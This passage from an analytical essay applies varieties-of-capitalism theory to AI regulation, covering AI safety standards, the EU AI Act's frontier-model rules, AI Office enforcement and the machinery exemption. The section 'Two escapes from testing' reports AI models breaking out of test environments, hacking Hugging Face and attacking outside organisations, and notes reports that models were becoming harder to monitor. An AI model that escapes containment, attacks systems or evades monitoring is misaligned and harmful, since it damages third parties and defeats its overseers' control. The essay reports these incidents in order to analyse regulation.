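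Some of these would be better evidence for the theory than others. Most governments protect large industries, so finding that Germany protects its car makers would prove little. The theory would have stronger support if coordinated countries outside the EU, such as Japan, relied on associations for information about AI and liberal countries did not. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Japan uses coordination and guidance to industry extensively, but so does Singapore, which Hall and Soskice did not classify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found six governance structures, more than a theory with two main types would lead us to expect.

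The theory is also more useful for explaining how governments pursue their aims than what those aims are. Chhangani and Kumar observe that the United States and the EU have broadly similar objectives for AI, including managing its risks, but disagree over how to achieve them. Institutions might explain that kind of disagreement, but they would be less help in explaining why a government suddenly stopped worrying about a risk.

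### Two readings of "fit"

Hall and Soskice say a policy fits a country if it suits how firms there already coordinate. The theory supports two opposite answers to the separate question of whether a country's way of making policy suits frontier AI.

One answer is that a fast-changing technology needs rules that change quickly. A government that takes three years to revise its rules will always be regulating old models. On this view, liberal economies have the advantage if they change their rules faster.

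The opposite answer is that coordinated economies have the advantage, because a dangerous technology needs a cautious regime. Some mistakes are permanent, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A country that consults everyone affected before it changes a rule is less likely to drop a safeguard because of a passing enthusiasm. Steady rules also encourage companies to invest in safety work that takes years to pay off.

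In *AI regulation tradeoffs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan (2025) writes that the United States tends to regulate too little and too late, and the EU too much and too soon. He suggests that the world may be best off if the two keep taking different approaches. His account fits poorly with the idea that liberal governments act faster, because he describes Europe as acting first.

The case for coordinated caution has a further weakness, because slow procedures make existing policy hard to change whether it is strict or lax. In a country where many groups can block change, a legal requirement to test models before release will probably survive industry lobbying, but if the law requires nothing, the same groups can block the first safety rule. Speed has a similar problem, since a government that can impose a safeguard in a month can abolish it just as quickly.

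The choice between the two readings therefore depends partly on current law and on whether mistakes can be reversed. A country could also combine them by putting lasting duties in a statute and letting a specialised body revise the technical details. German training policy works somewhat like this. According to Wood, framework laws give chambers of commerce sole authority to supervise training in companies, which keeps the system stable without requiring parliament to manage it. It is less clear whether such a body could keep up with frontier AI, which changes much faster than occupational skills.

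### A sudden jump in hacking ability

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on 100 simulated company networks. Its previous model broke into 5 of them without human help, and the new one breaks into 60. Suppose also that an open-weight model with the same ability will appear in about six months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the current lag in cyber capabilities. Real countries mix both kinds of institution, but this example considers what a pure version of each would do.

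In the coordinated economy, the developer reports the result in confidence to its industry association. The association's experts check the tests and contact other associations, whose members run banks, hospitals and power stations and need to repair their systems. They also negotiate an agreement among rival developers to delay releasing their models. A company that released its model early would lose the others' trust and its share of their joint research. The ministry hears about the problem while there is still time to act, and can later turn the agreement into a formal standard.

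This works only if the developer belongs to the association, and a foreign company may not be a member. The talks could also take too long. If the members need eight months to agree, the open-weight model will already have been available for two months by the time they do. Small businesses that belong to no association may hear nothing. The association might also keep the result secret to protect the developer, even when the public needs a warning.

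In the liberal economy, the checks on a developer don't depend on anyone trusting the government. A disclosure law requires the developer to report the result to a public agency, and if managers keep quiet, an employee can go to the agency or the press. Insurers may raise their prices, and the prospect of lawsuits gives the developer a reason to delay the release or sell access only to customers it has checked. If the agency has the power, it can restrict such models within weeks, without first getting the industry's agreement.

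But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and a victim may be unable to show which model an attacker used. A developer that must report dangerous results has a reason not to look for them. It also risks losing customers if it waits to release a model and its rivals do not, and antitrust law may discourage the companies from agreeing to wait. Criminals could even learn from a published report what the model can help them do.

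The coordinated economy would probably be better at warning likely victims, and the liberal one at dealing with a developer that refuses to cooperate. Both need officials who can tell whether 60 successful break-ins out of 100 on simulated networks is alarming or whether the networks were too easy. The theory gives little basis for predicting which country would have them. Flexible labour markets make it easier for experts to move from a developer to a government agency, but also for the developer to hire them back.

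### Earlier applications to AI and climate

Of the researchers who have applied comparative political economy to AI, Musckaan Chauhan and Isabel Perera come closest to the question of governance. In *Artificial intelligence* (2024), they argue that anyone designing AI regulation should consider how the preferences of workers and firms combine, and which institutions constrain them. They add that AI, unlike earlier kinds of automation, affects well-paid people in non-routine jobs. If so, the unions and associations that grew up around factory work may not represent the people with the most at stake. A working paper with nearly the same title, *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that political scientists have been imprecise about what AI is and how it differs from older technologies. It suggests that greater precision could alter or even reverse their mostly gloomy view of AI.

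Other applications of the theory deal with jobs and innovation rather than the control of dangerous models. Sidorov's thesis (2023) compared AI's potential effects on workers in the United States and Germany. The encyclopedia entry *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Badawi and Majzoub, 2027) associates liberal economies with rapid breakthroughs and disrupted labour markets, and coordinated ones with gradual adoption and stronger protection for workers. This is what Hall and Soskice would have expected, but the claim about breakthroughs fits the United States much better than Britain or Canada.

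Climate policy is a closer parallel to AI safety, because in both cases governments want companies to reduce a harm that falls mostly on other people. In *Varieties of Capitalism and Technological Innovation for Climate Change Mitigation*, Mikler and Harrison (2012) compared the kinds of innovation that each type of economy favours with the technology needed to cut carbon emissions. They found that America's liberal form of capitalism made climate change harder to address there than in Germany or Japan, even though America is known for radical innovation. In their view, this explains why America has not led on climate as much as a lack of political will does.

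This supports the suspicion that a country can be good at inventing things but bad at directing invention towards a public goal. But it is weak evidence about liberal economies in general, because the United States again represents the whole group. Other differences between the three countries could also explain the result. Japan, for example, imports most of its fuel, so it has a clear reason to use less. Cigna (2025), in *The Comparative Political Economy of the Green Transition*, notes that earlier research either covered few countries or looked at narrow parts of the transition. Policy may also differ between industries in the same country. Meckling and Nahm report that how far governments push mature industries towards cleaner technology has varied considerably across countries and sectors.

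Climate policy also involves a much easier information problem than AI governance. Officials can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns, without asking companies to reveal secrets, and a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whichever company emits it. A frontier model can have abilities that even its developer has not discovered. Mikler and Harrison's result is therefore least informative about how a government finds out what firms know, the part of governance that Hall and Soskice's argument mainly concerns.

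## Who writes the technical standards for AI safety

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Engineers cannot test a product against the word "appropriate", so technical standards describe the tests, records and procedures that are good enough. Experts from companies write most of these standards. The theory makes its most specific prediction here, which is that coordinated economies should agree on such standards more easily than liberal ones.

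### German committees and American competition

German firms began writing national standards together during the First World War. Jay Tate's chapter on standards in Hall and Soskice's book describes how four separate war ministries struggled to replace parts for weapons, vehicles and telephones because no common standards existed. In 1917 the main engineering association set up a private committee, which grew into DIN, the German standards institute. In 1975 DIN signed a contract with the federal government, which recognised it as the national standards body and promised to use its standards in law and public purchasing. Industry supported the deal partly to fend off Social Democratic plans for more state control.

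The United States has no single national body that writes standards. Tate counted about 400 American organisations writing them in the mid-1990s. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits some of these organisations, but its charter forbids it from writing standards itself. After Congress loosened antitrust law in 1993, companies also formed many informal consortia, and in some of these a few large firms kept control of the resulting standards.

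Tate's examples from computing mostly favour the American approach. In the 1980s several American computer companies backed formal international standards that would let different operating systems communicate. The effort had failed by 1990, at an estimated cost of $500 million. The engineers who wrote the Internet's standards, by contrast, accepted a proposal only after at least two working versions could exchange data. In Germany, Tate called DIN's procedures "sturdy but somewhat sluggish", and software companies including SAP tended to abandon DIN entirely.

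Mobile telephony is the main counterexample. European firms agreed on the GSM standard through a common institute, and the standard put them ahead of their American rivals. But phones and networks from different companies have to work together, so every firm gained from a single standard. AI developers have less reason to agree on a safety standard, since their models work just as well without one.

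### Europe's advantage in international committees

Two Geneva organisations, ISO and IEC, produce most international product standards. Each country sends one delegation and has one vote in the final stages, and a delegation that objects to a draft must give technical reasons. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, argue that this system favours countries whose firms hear about a proposal early and present a common position. European countries usually have a single national standards body, which tells firms about proposals and conveys their agreed position to the international organisations. American bodies compete for members, so they treat information about proposals as something to sell.

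A 2001–02 survey drew 1,385 responses from firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The firms were in five manufacturing industries, including chemicals and medical devices.

| Survey result | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Think standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |
| Know about a new standard by the last stage at which they can influence it | under 70% | 83% |
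| Often ask their national standards body to act for them | 3% | 16% |

Büthe and Mattli also compared firms after allowing for differences such as size and dependence on exports. The European firms were 11.5 percentage points more likely to be involved at least sometimes in writing an international standard.

This is good evidence that domestic institutions matter, but it doesn't fit the division between liberal and coordinated economies well. Britain is a liberal economy but belongs on the European side here because it has a single national body, the British Standards Institution (BSI). The American disadvantage also disappears in finance. Büthe and Mattli report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that American interests tend to prevail in international accounting rules, because American institutions in that field do spread information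 and combine firms' views. A country's influence therefore seems to depend on how it organises standard-setting in a particular field, which its type of economy predicts only loosely.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A European harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write AI standards by 30 April 2025 in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee the two organisations had set up in 2021.

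JTC 21's working groups draft a standard and send it to national standards bodies and the public for comment, a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after publication, the Commission checks the text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity only after this listing. The presumption means that the authorities have to show that the company's product breaks the law.

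The committee missed its April 2025 deadline for the standards. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. When the study came out in March 2025, a month before the deadline, the organisations still had only draft standards to prepare from.

That October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations took exceptional measures to try to finish by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. They also let the committee skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed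 for the "long-overdue standards" at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen a month later.

The first standard, EN 18286, describes the quality management system (internal procedures, documents and controls) that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it takes legal effect on 14 October 2026, more than 17 months after the original deadline. The standard covers one of the ten areas in the request.

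By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support, moving the main high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 (Raposo, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also cites member states' delays in setting up their own authorities and inspection arrangements.

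EN 18286 belongs to a family of quality management standards that Tate regarded as a British and distinctly liberal invention. BSI issued a general standard in 1979, and a modified version became the international ISO 9000 series in 1987. British firms liked such standards because they could reduce legal and insurance costs. Tate objected that certification shows only that a company manages its work consistently, not that its products are good. Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance, which gives the standard a narrower purpose. Tate's objection still partly applies, because a company can document a test thoroughly even if the test misses the main danger.

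### Who sits on the committee

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. About 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Members come from companies, universities and campaign groups, and from organisations that EU law recognises as representing consumers, workers and small businesses. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that one of these organisations, the consumer body ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

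In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted more than half of JTC 21's members as coming from companies or consultancies, including Google and Microsoft. Attending meetings for years is expensive, and employers usually pay. The EU offsets some of the cost through a fellowship programme, which the European Commission says has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards. That averages only about €8,000 each. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings but do not draft the standards.

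The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complaint about the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. The Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November. Such complaints are predictable when private associations write rules with legal effect. People whom an AI system has turned down for a job have more reason to want to know who decided how accurate it had to be than a German manufacturer, which may be content for its association to settle the size of a screw.

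### No European standard for frontier models

JTC 21 is writing standards for high-risk systems only. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission did not include them in its request. It has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for those models, but following the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity.

The standards can still apply to a frontier model indirectly. If a company builds one into software for ranking job applicants, that software is a high-risk system and its provider can use EN 18286. But the standard was not designed to test whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station. Europe's coordinated process has so far produced nothing that addresses the dangers specific to frontier AI.

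### The American route

The closest American counterpart is a framework on AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Congress asked for the framework, and NIST published it in January 2023 after consulting companies, researchers and the public. Under its four parts, a company assigns responsibility for risks (govern), works out whom its system could harm (map), tests for those harms (measure) and acts on the results (manage). In July 2024 NIST added guidance on 12 risks of generative AI, including help with making chemical or biological weapons.

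Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a limit on acceptable risk. A developer can measure a risk, decide it is acceptable, and still truthfully claim to follow the framework. But voluntary guidance can later acquire legal weight. A 2025 Texas law protects companies that find their own violations through internal review if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

NIST's AI framework is an exception to the usual pattern of competing private bodies writing standards. Tate noted this kind of exception, observing that some of the best-coordinated American standards, such as the Internet's basic protocols, began as government projects. He also described how easily such efforts can lose political support. Herbert Hoover gave NIST's predecessor a larger role in industrial standards, and the Roosevelt administration cut most of the funding for that work in 1933. NIST's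 AI framework has met political pressure too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. American standard-writers, unlike those in JTC 21, therefore have colleagues in the same agency who regularly examine frontier models.

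Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to write a company safety policy. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

The Forum resembles the consortia that Tate described more than it resembles DIN. A few large companies control it, no contract with the government gives its recommendations legal effect, and a developer can stay outside. This weakens the apparent evidence against the theory, which is that American firms in a new industry built an association within a few years. The Forum's first six members were all American, so their agreements do not bind the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models. Its strength is knowledge, since its members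 can draw on tests of models that nobody else has seen.

### The international committee

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI, SC 42, began work in 2017. Büthe and Mattli's theory suggests that Europeans should be especially influential there. However, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the committee's secretariat, and Büthe and Mattli note that a secretariat offers opportunities to set the agenda.

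SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023 and describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. European standards bodies can adopt international standards in full, and the EU prefers to rely on them where it can. But the European Commission decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act and asked for a separate European standard, which became EN 18286. ISO's management standards treat risk mainly as a threat to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.

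Europe was probably too late, rather than unable, to get what it needed from SC 42, because the Act's final text did not exist when the international standard came out. JTC 21 has since moved faster than SC 42 in at least one case. Smith reports that EN 18286 reached its enquiry before a separate ISO/IEC draft that Europe also planned to adopt.

### Did coordination work better?

The prediction is wrong about speed. NIST published guidance on generative AI more than two years before the first European AI standard took legal effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe, because guidance is easier to finish when little depends on it. A European standard can shift the burden of proof in companies' favour, so they have good reason to argue over every clause.

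There is little sign that frontier developers use European standards more than international ones. EN 18286, a European standard, is too new to judge, while Amazon, Google and Anthropic had obtained certificates for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for some of their services by early 2025. It is also unclear which standards are better, because nobody has shown that companies following any of them cause less harm.

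Unlike the United States, Europe has produced a single text that companies can rely on in all 27 member states. BSI, which remains a member of CEN, has published it in Britain too. This supports a weaker version of the prediction, that coordinated standard-setting is more likely to end in a single standard with legal force. However, it does not isolate the effect of coordinated economies, because France, Ireland and Britain take part in JTC 21 alongside Germany and Denmark, and the pressure to agree came from an EU law.

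The consensus procedure explains some of the delay. CEN and CENELEC evidently thought so, because they responded by letting fewer people draft and dropping a vote. The EU's legislators also contributed. The Commission sent its request more than a year before the Act became law and later had to revise it, so the committee spent its first year working towards requirements that could still change.

Immature science probably matters more for the unfinished standards. The committee first finished its management standard, which required little agreement on how to measure what an AI system does. A useful robustness standard has to specify which tests to run and what result is good enough, and researchers still disagree about both. One finished standard is weak evidence for this explanation, but it is the one that would be expected first if the explanation were right.

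The absence of frontier developers is a poor explanation, because Google and Microsoft had people on the committee and writing standards for most high-risk products does not require knowledge of unreleased models. Their absence would be a much more serious problem if the Commission requested a standard for frontier models, because a few American and Chinese companies have most of the relevant experience.

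Defenders of the European approach can argue that standards written slowly last longer, because a text that has survived objections from every side should need fewer corrections. The American framework, by contrast, faced a politically motivated revision within three years.

Whether durability makes up for delay depends on how fast the technology moves. Suppose one body takes a year to write a standard that stays useful for two years, and starts a replacement only when the old one is out of date. It will have a useful standard in place two-thirds of the time. A body that takes three years needs each standard to stay useful for six years to match that. Six years is realistic for record-keeping, and ISO 9000 has lasted for decades with revisions. It is much less realistic for a test of hacking ability, which a new model can make obsolete in months.

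The measures of October 2025 also weaken this defence. When JTC 21 skips the formal vote, it leaves the enquiry comments for the next version, and CEN-CENELEC has told it to start on that version immediately after publication. A company that follows such a standard will know from the start that a revision is coming.

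## How the European Union regulates frontier models and industrial AI

The European Union's AI law only indirectly tests what Hall and Soskice's theory predicts for coordinated market economies, because they put just seven of the 27 member states in that category. The others include liberal Ireland, ambiguous cases such as France and Italy, and 14 countries that Hall and Soskice did not classify, most of them in central and eastern Europe. All 27 share one AI Act, so it is more useful to look at what individual governments asked for and how EU officials find out what developers know.

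### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated AI much like any other product that can hurt people. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk uses. The Commission's overview *AI Act* gives examples of these uses, including software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan, and the safety components of surgical robots. Companies that provide such systems must manage the systems' risks and usually certify their own compliance. National authorities can then check products on the market.

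ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The draft classified AI by its use, which did not suit general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. As Crum explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), legislators added separate rules for such models and put a new AI Office inside the Commission in charge of enforcing them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

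A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a short piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over it.

A developer can estimate how much computation training will take before it starts, which makes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations easy to apply. But the amount of computation doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is. If better algorithms made training three times as efficient, a developer could match a model that had taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations with about 0.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

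The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the systemic risks, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Crum's 2025 statement that the Act was completely silent on existential threats is therefore no longer a good guide to how the Commission applies it.

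### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess these risks but gives little detail about how. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a code of practice that would supply the detail. About 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part, and the experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

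Two chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. A third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the third chapter must write down which risks it will accept and how it will measure them. Before releasing a model, it must test the model against those limits and send the AI Office a report that justifies the release. It must normally also let independent evaluators test the model. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

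OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

This process matches neither of the traditions Tate described for technical standards. Companies commented on the drafts but did not write them, unlike in a German standards committee, and no industry association bargained for them. Crum reads the arrangement as an admission that regulators would struggle to keep up with the technology unless the firms took part. The code still leaves developers to set many of their own limits, so its value depends on whether anyone can check those limits.

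### The AI Office since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order changes and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. It can also demand documents and obtain access to a model to test it, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR.

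The maximum fine for a model developer is 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. Losing the European market could cost much more. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

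The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many worked on research funding or spreading the use of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a campaign group, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The group wants stricter enforcement, so its estimate is probably high.

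Outside experts make up for some of this. The Commission has set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists and recruited Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser. Oxford is outside the EU, and Abate trained and worked partly in California. A regulator can evidently hire from liberal economies without being in one, but it then has to compete with the salaries developers pay.

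### Two escapes from testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. These incidents were the AI Office's first serious cases.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their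 models.

By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules.

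The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the escapes as failures to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act allows this. If it does not, the EU's main law on frontier AI has a large gap, because a model that can escape is dangerous even before anyone sells it.

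Crum had predicted most of this sequence. He expected fines only after a long exchange in which officials identify a risk and the company replies and gets a chance to fix the problem. He allowed for a faster response if AI caused a sudden major crisis. Two break-outs in one summer might have counted as such a crisis, but the Commission has so far gone step by step.

### Learning from developers without associations

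The theory predicts that governments in coordinated economies will learn about AI through business associations, and that those in liberal economies will rely on disclosure duties, lawsuits and whistleblowers. For frontier models, the AI Office mostly uses the liberal methods. It requires reports from developers and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a tool for complaints. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also report that developer.

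But the office prefers to start by talking to developers. On its help site for the Act, the European Commission calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. Mätzler, who represents developers in their dealings with the office, found its supervision very cooperative before August 2026. This cooperation resembles the trust that Hall and Soskice associated with coordinated economies, except that the office deals with each company directly. Hall and Soskice thought firms would share more with an association than with a powerful government. The office found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate, which is some evidence that they were right to worry about direct requests.

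Associations inform EU lawmakers about industrial uses of AI. In 2026, for example, German engineering associations supplied examples of machines that would have to go through two approval procedures. This fits the narrower version of the prediction, that associations know about AI use in factories but not about unreleased models. Associations also choose which cases to pass on, and those from the German associations all supported lighter rules.

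Neither method solves the problem of verification. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain, two other groups and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own reports. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The office has the legal power to run its own tests, so it is more likely to be limited by a lack of skilled staff and equipment, which Hall and Soskice's theory barely covers.

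### Fast to amend, slow to finish

The theory also predicts that liberal economies change their rules faster while coordinated ones keep theirs more stable. The EU does not clearly fit either pattern. It took more than three years to pass the AI Act, but legislators agreed on rules for general-purpose models within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took about seven months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to final approval in June 2026.

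The omnibus moved the start of the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and the start of those for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. This counts against the idea that a consensual system offers companies steady rules. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had done nothing gained sixteen months. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they mostly delayed deadlines. On that view, the law's content stayed fairly steady while its timetable changed.

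Businesses still find the EU slow to remove rules. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. Many thought an institution built to write laws was bad at undoing them. If they are right, the cause lies in the EU's procedures, and a German or Irish government acting alone might behave differently.

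The EU sensibly separates lasting duties for frontier models from details that it can revise. The Act contains the duty to assess systemic risk, while the methods are in a code that the Commission can update without asking the Parliament and 27 governments to pass a law. The first version of the code is only about a year and a half old, so it is not yet known whether the Commission will update it quickly enough.

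### What France and Germany wanted in 2023

In November 2023, when the Act was nearly finished, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lay in how people used AI rather than in the technology itself.

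The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the agreement of December 2023 included them. The governments had proposed a code as a substitute for binding law, but it became a way to comply with the law.

The theory predicts that Germany will protect the industries its institutions favour, such as machinery and cars. This position did nearly the opposite. A law that regulates the uses of models, but not the models themselves, puts most of the burden on manufacturers that build them into products. Strict duties on model developers would have helped those manufacturers, which cannot easily test a model they did not train. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had the most to gain from self-regulation, and both had lobbied against strict rules.

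A defender of the theory could reply that governments also protect industries they hope to have. That seems true, but it greatly weakens the prediction, because nearly every government hoped for an AI industry in 2023. Such hopes may also explain why Germany's priorities later changed. By 2026 Aleph Alpha had given up competing at the frontier, and the German government was campaigning for machine makers.

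*Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis (Haziyev, 2025), uses the varieties of capitalism framework to explain how French and German aims differed. It finds that France, with its centralised state and wish for strategic autonomy, concentrated on general-purpose models and wanted to create European champions. Germany was more cautious and cared more about legal clarity and proportionate duties for high-risk uses. Haziyev attributes Germany's position to its coordinated economy, federal structure and public debate centred on ethics.

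The contrast is plausible, but the thesis combines five theories and compares only two countries, so it cannot show how much the type of economy mattered. The two governments also took the same side on foundation models in 2023. If institutions determined what governments wanted, one with a state-led economy and one with a coordinated economy should not have agreed so easily.

### The machinery exemption

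The omnibus is a better case for the theory. Many products that contain AI, such as machines and medical devices, already have their own EU safety laws. The Act lists these laws in two sections of an annex. Its high-risk rules apply directly only to products under Section A. For products under Section B, the Commission has to write similar requirements into the product's own law. Cars were in Section B from the start, while machinery was in Section A.

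The VDMA, which represents German machinery makers, insisted on moving machinery to Section B and warned that a half-measure could be worse than the original Act. The electrical industry's association, ZVEI, went further in *Q A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026). It argued for merging the two sections and named machinery, radio equipment and medical devices as the most important cases. ZVEI said 48 associations supported this position and wanted a single approval procedure for each product with the same level of protection.

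In April 2026 the campaign won the support of German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who promised at the Hannover industrial fair to free industrial AI from the Act's restrictions, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). The newspaper junge Welt reported that Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, had threatened to redirect the company's planned AI investment if the Act did not change. On 21 April the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers wrote to the German digital ministry asking for help in the negotiations (*Bitte um Unterstützung im Trilog zum AI Act*, 2026).

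Ten EU governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked in February for clarity about the overlap with machinery law and for later deadlines (Digital Watch, *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*). The European Parliament took the associations' side in March, but Table.Media reported on 23 April that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Talks between Parliament and the member states broke down over this question at the end of April (Köver 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*).

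Negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 6 May. Under it, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Act still covers medical devices, toys and lifts, but the Commission may limit its application where a product's own law has similar rules on AI, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament approved the compromise by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

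Germany's role fits the prediction. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Germany pushed hard to limit the Act's scope for industry, and the main beneficiary is an industry in which coordinated economies specialise. But most governments would defend a large exporter that threatened to invest elsewhere. Germany's campaign also failed for medical devices, and it needed support from the European Parliament, which represents all 27 member states.

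Industry's estimates of the saving are hard to assess. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a trade association's statement, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The saving could be much smaller, since this figure is a maximum and assumes that the company would otherwise have had to do all the work twice.

The exemption also has little to do with frontier AI. It covers things like the emergency brake on a forklift truck. The omnibus did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The theory therefore best explains the part of the Act that matters least for the most dangerous models. Those models come mainly from American companies, so European governments can regulate them strictly with little harm to their own manufacturers.

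### Employers and unions on different sides

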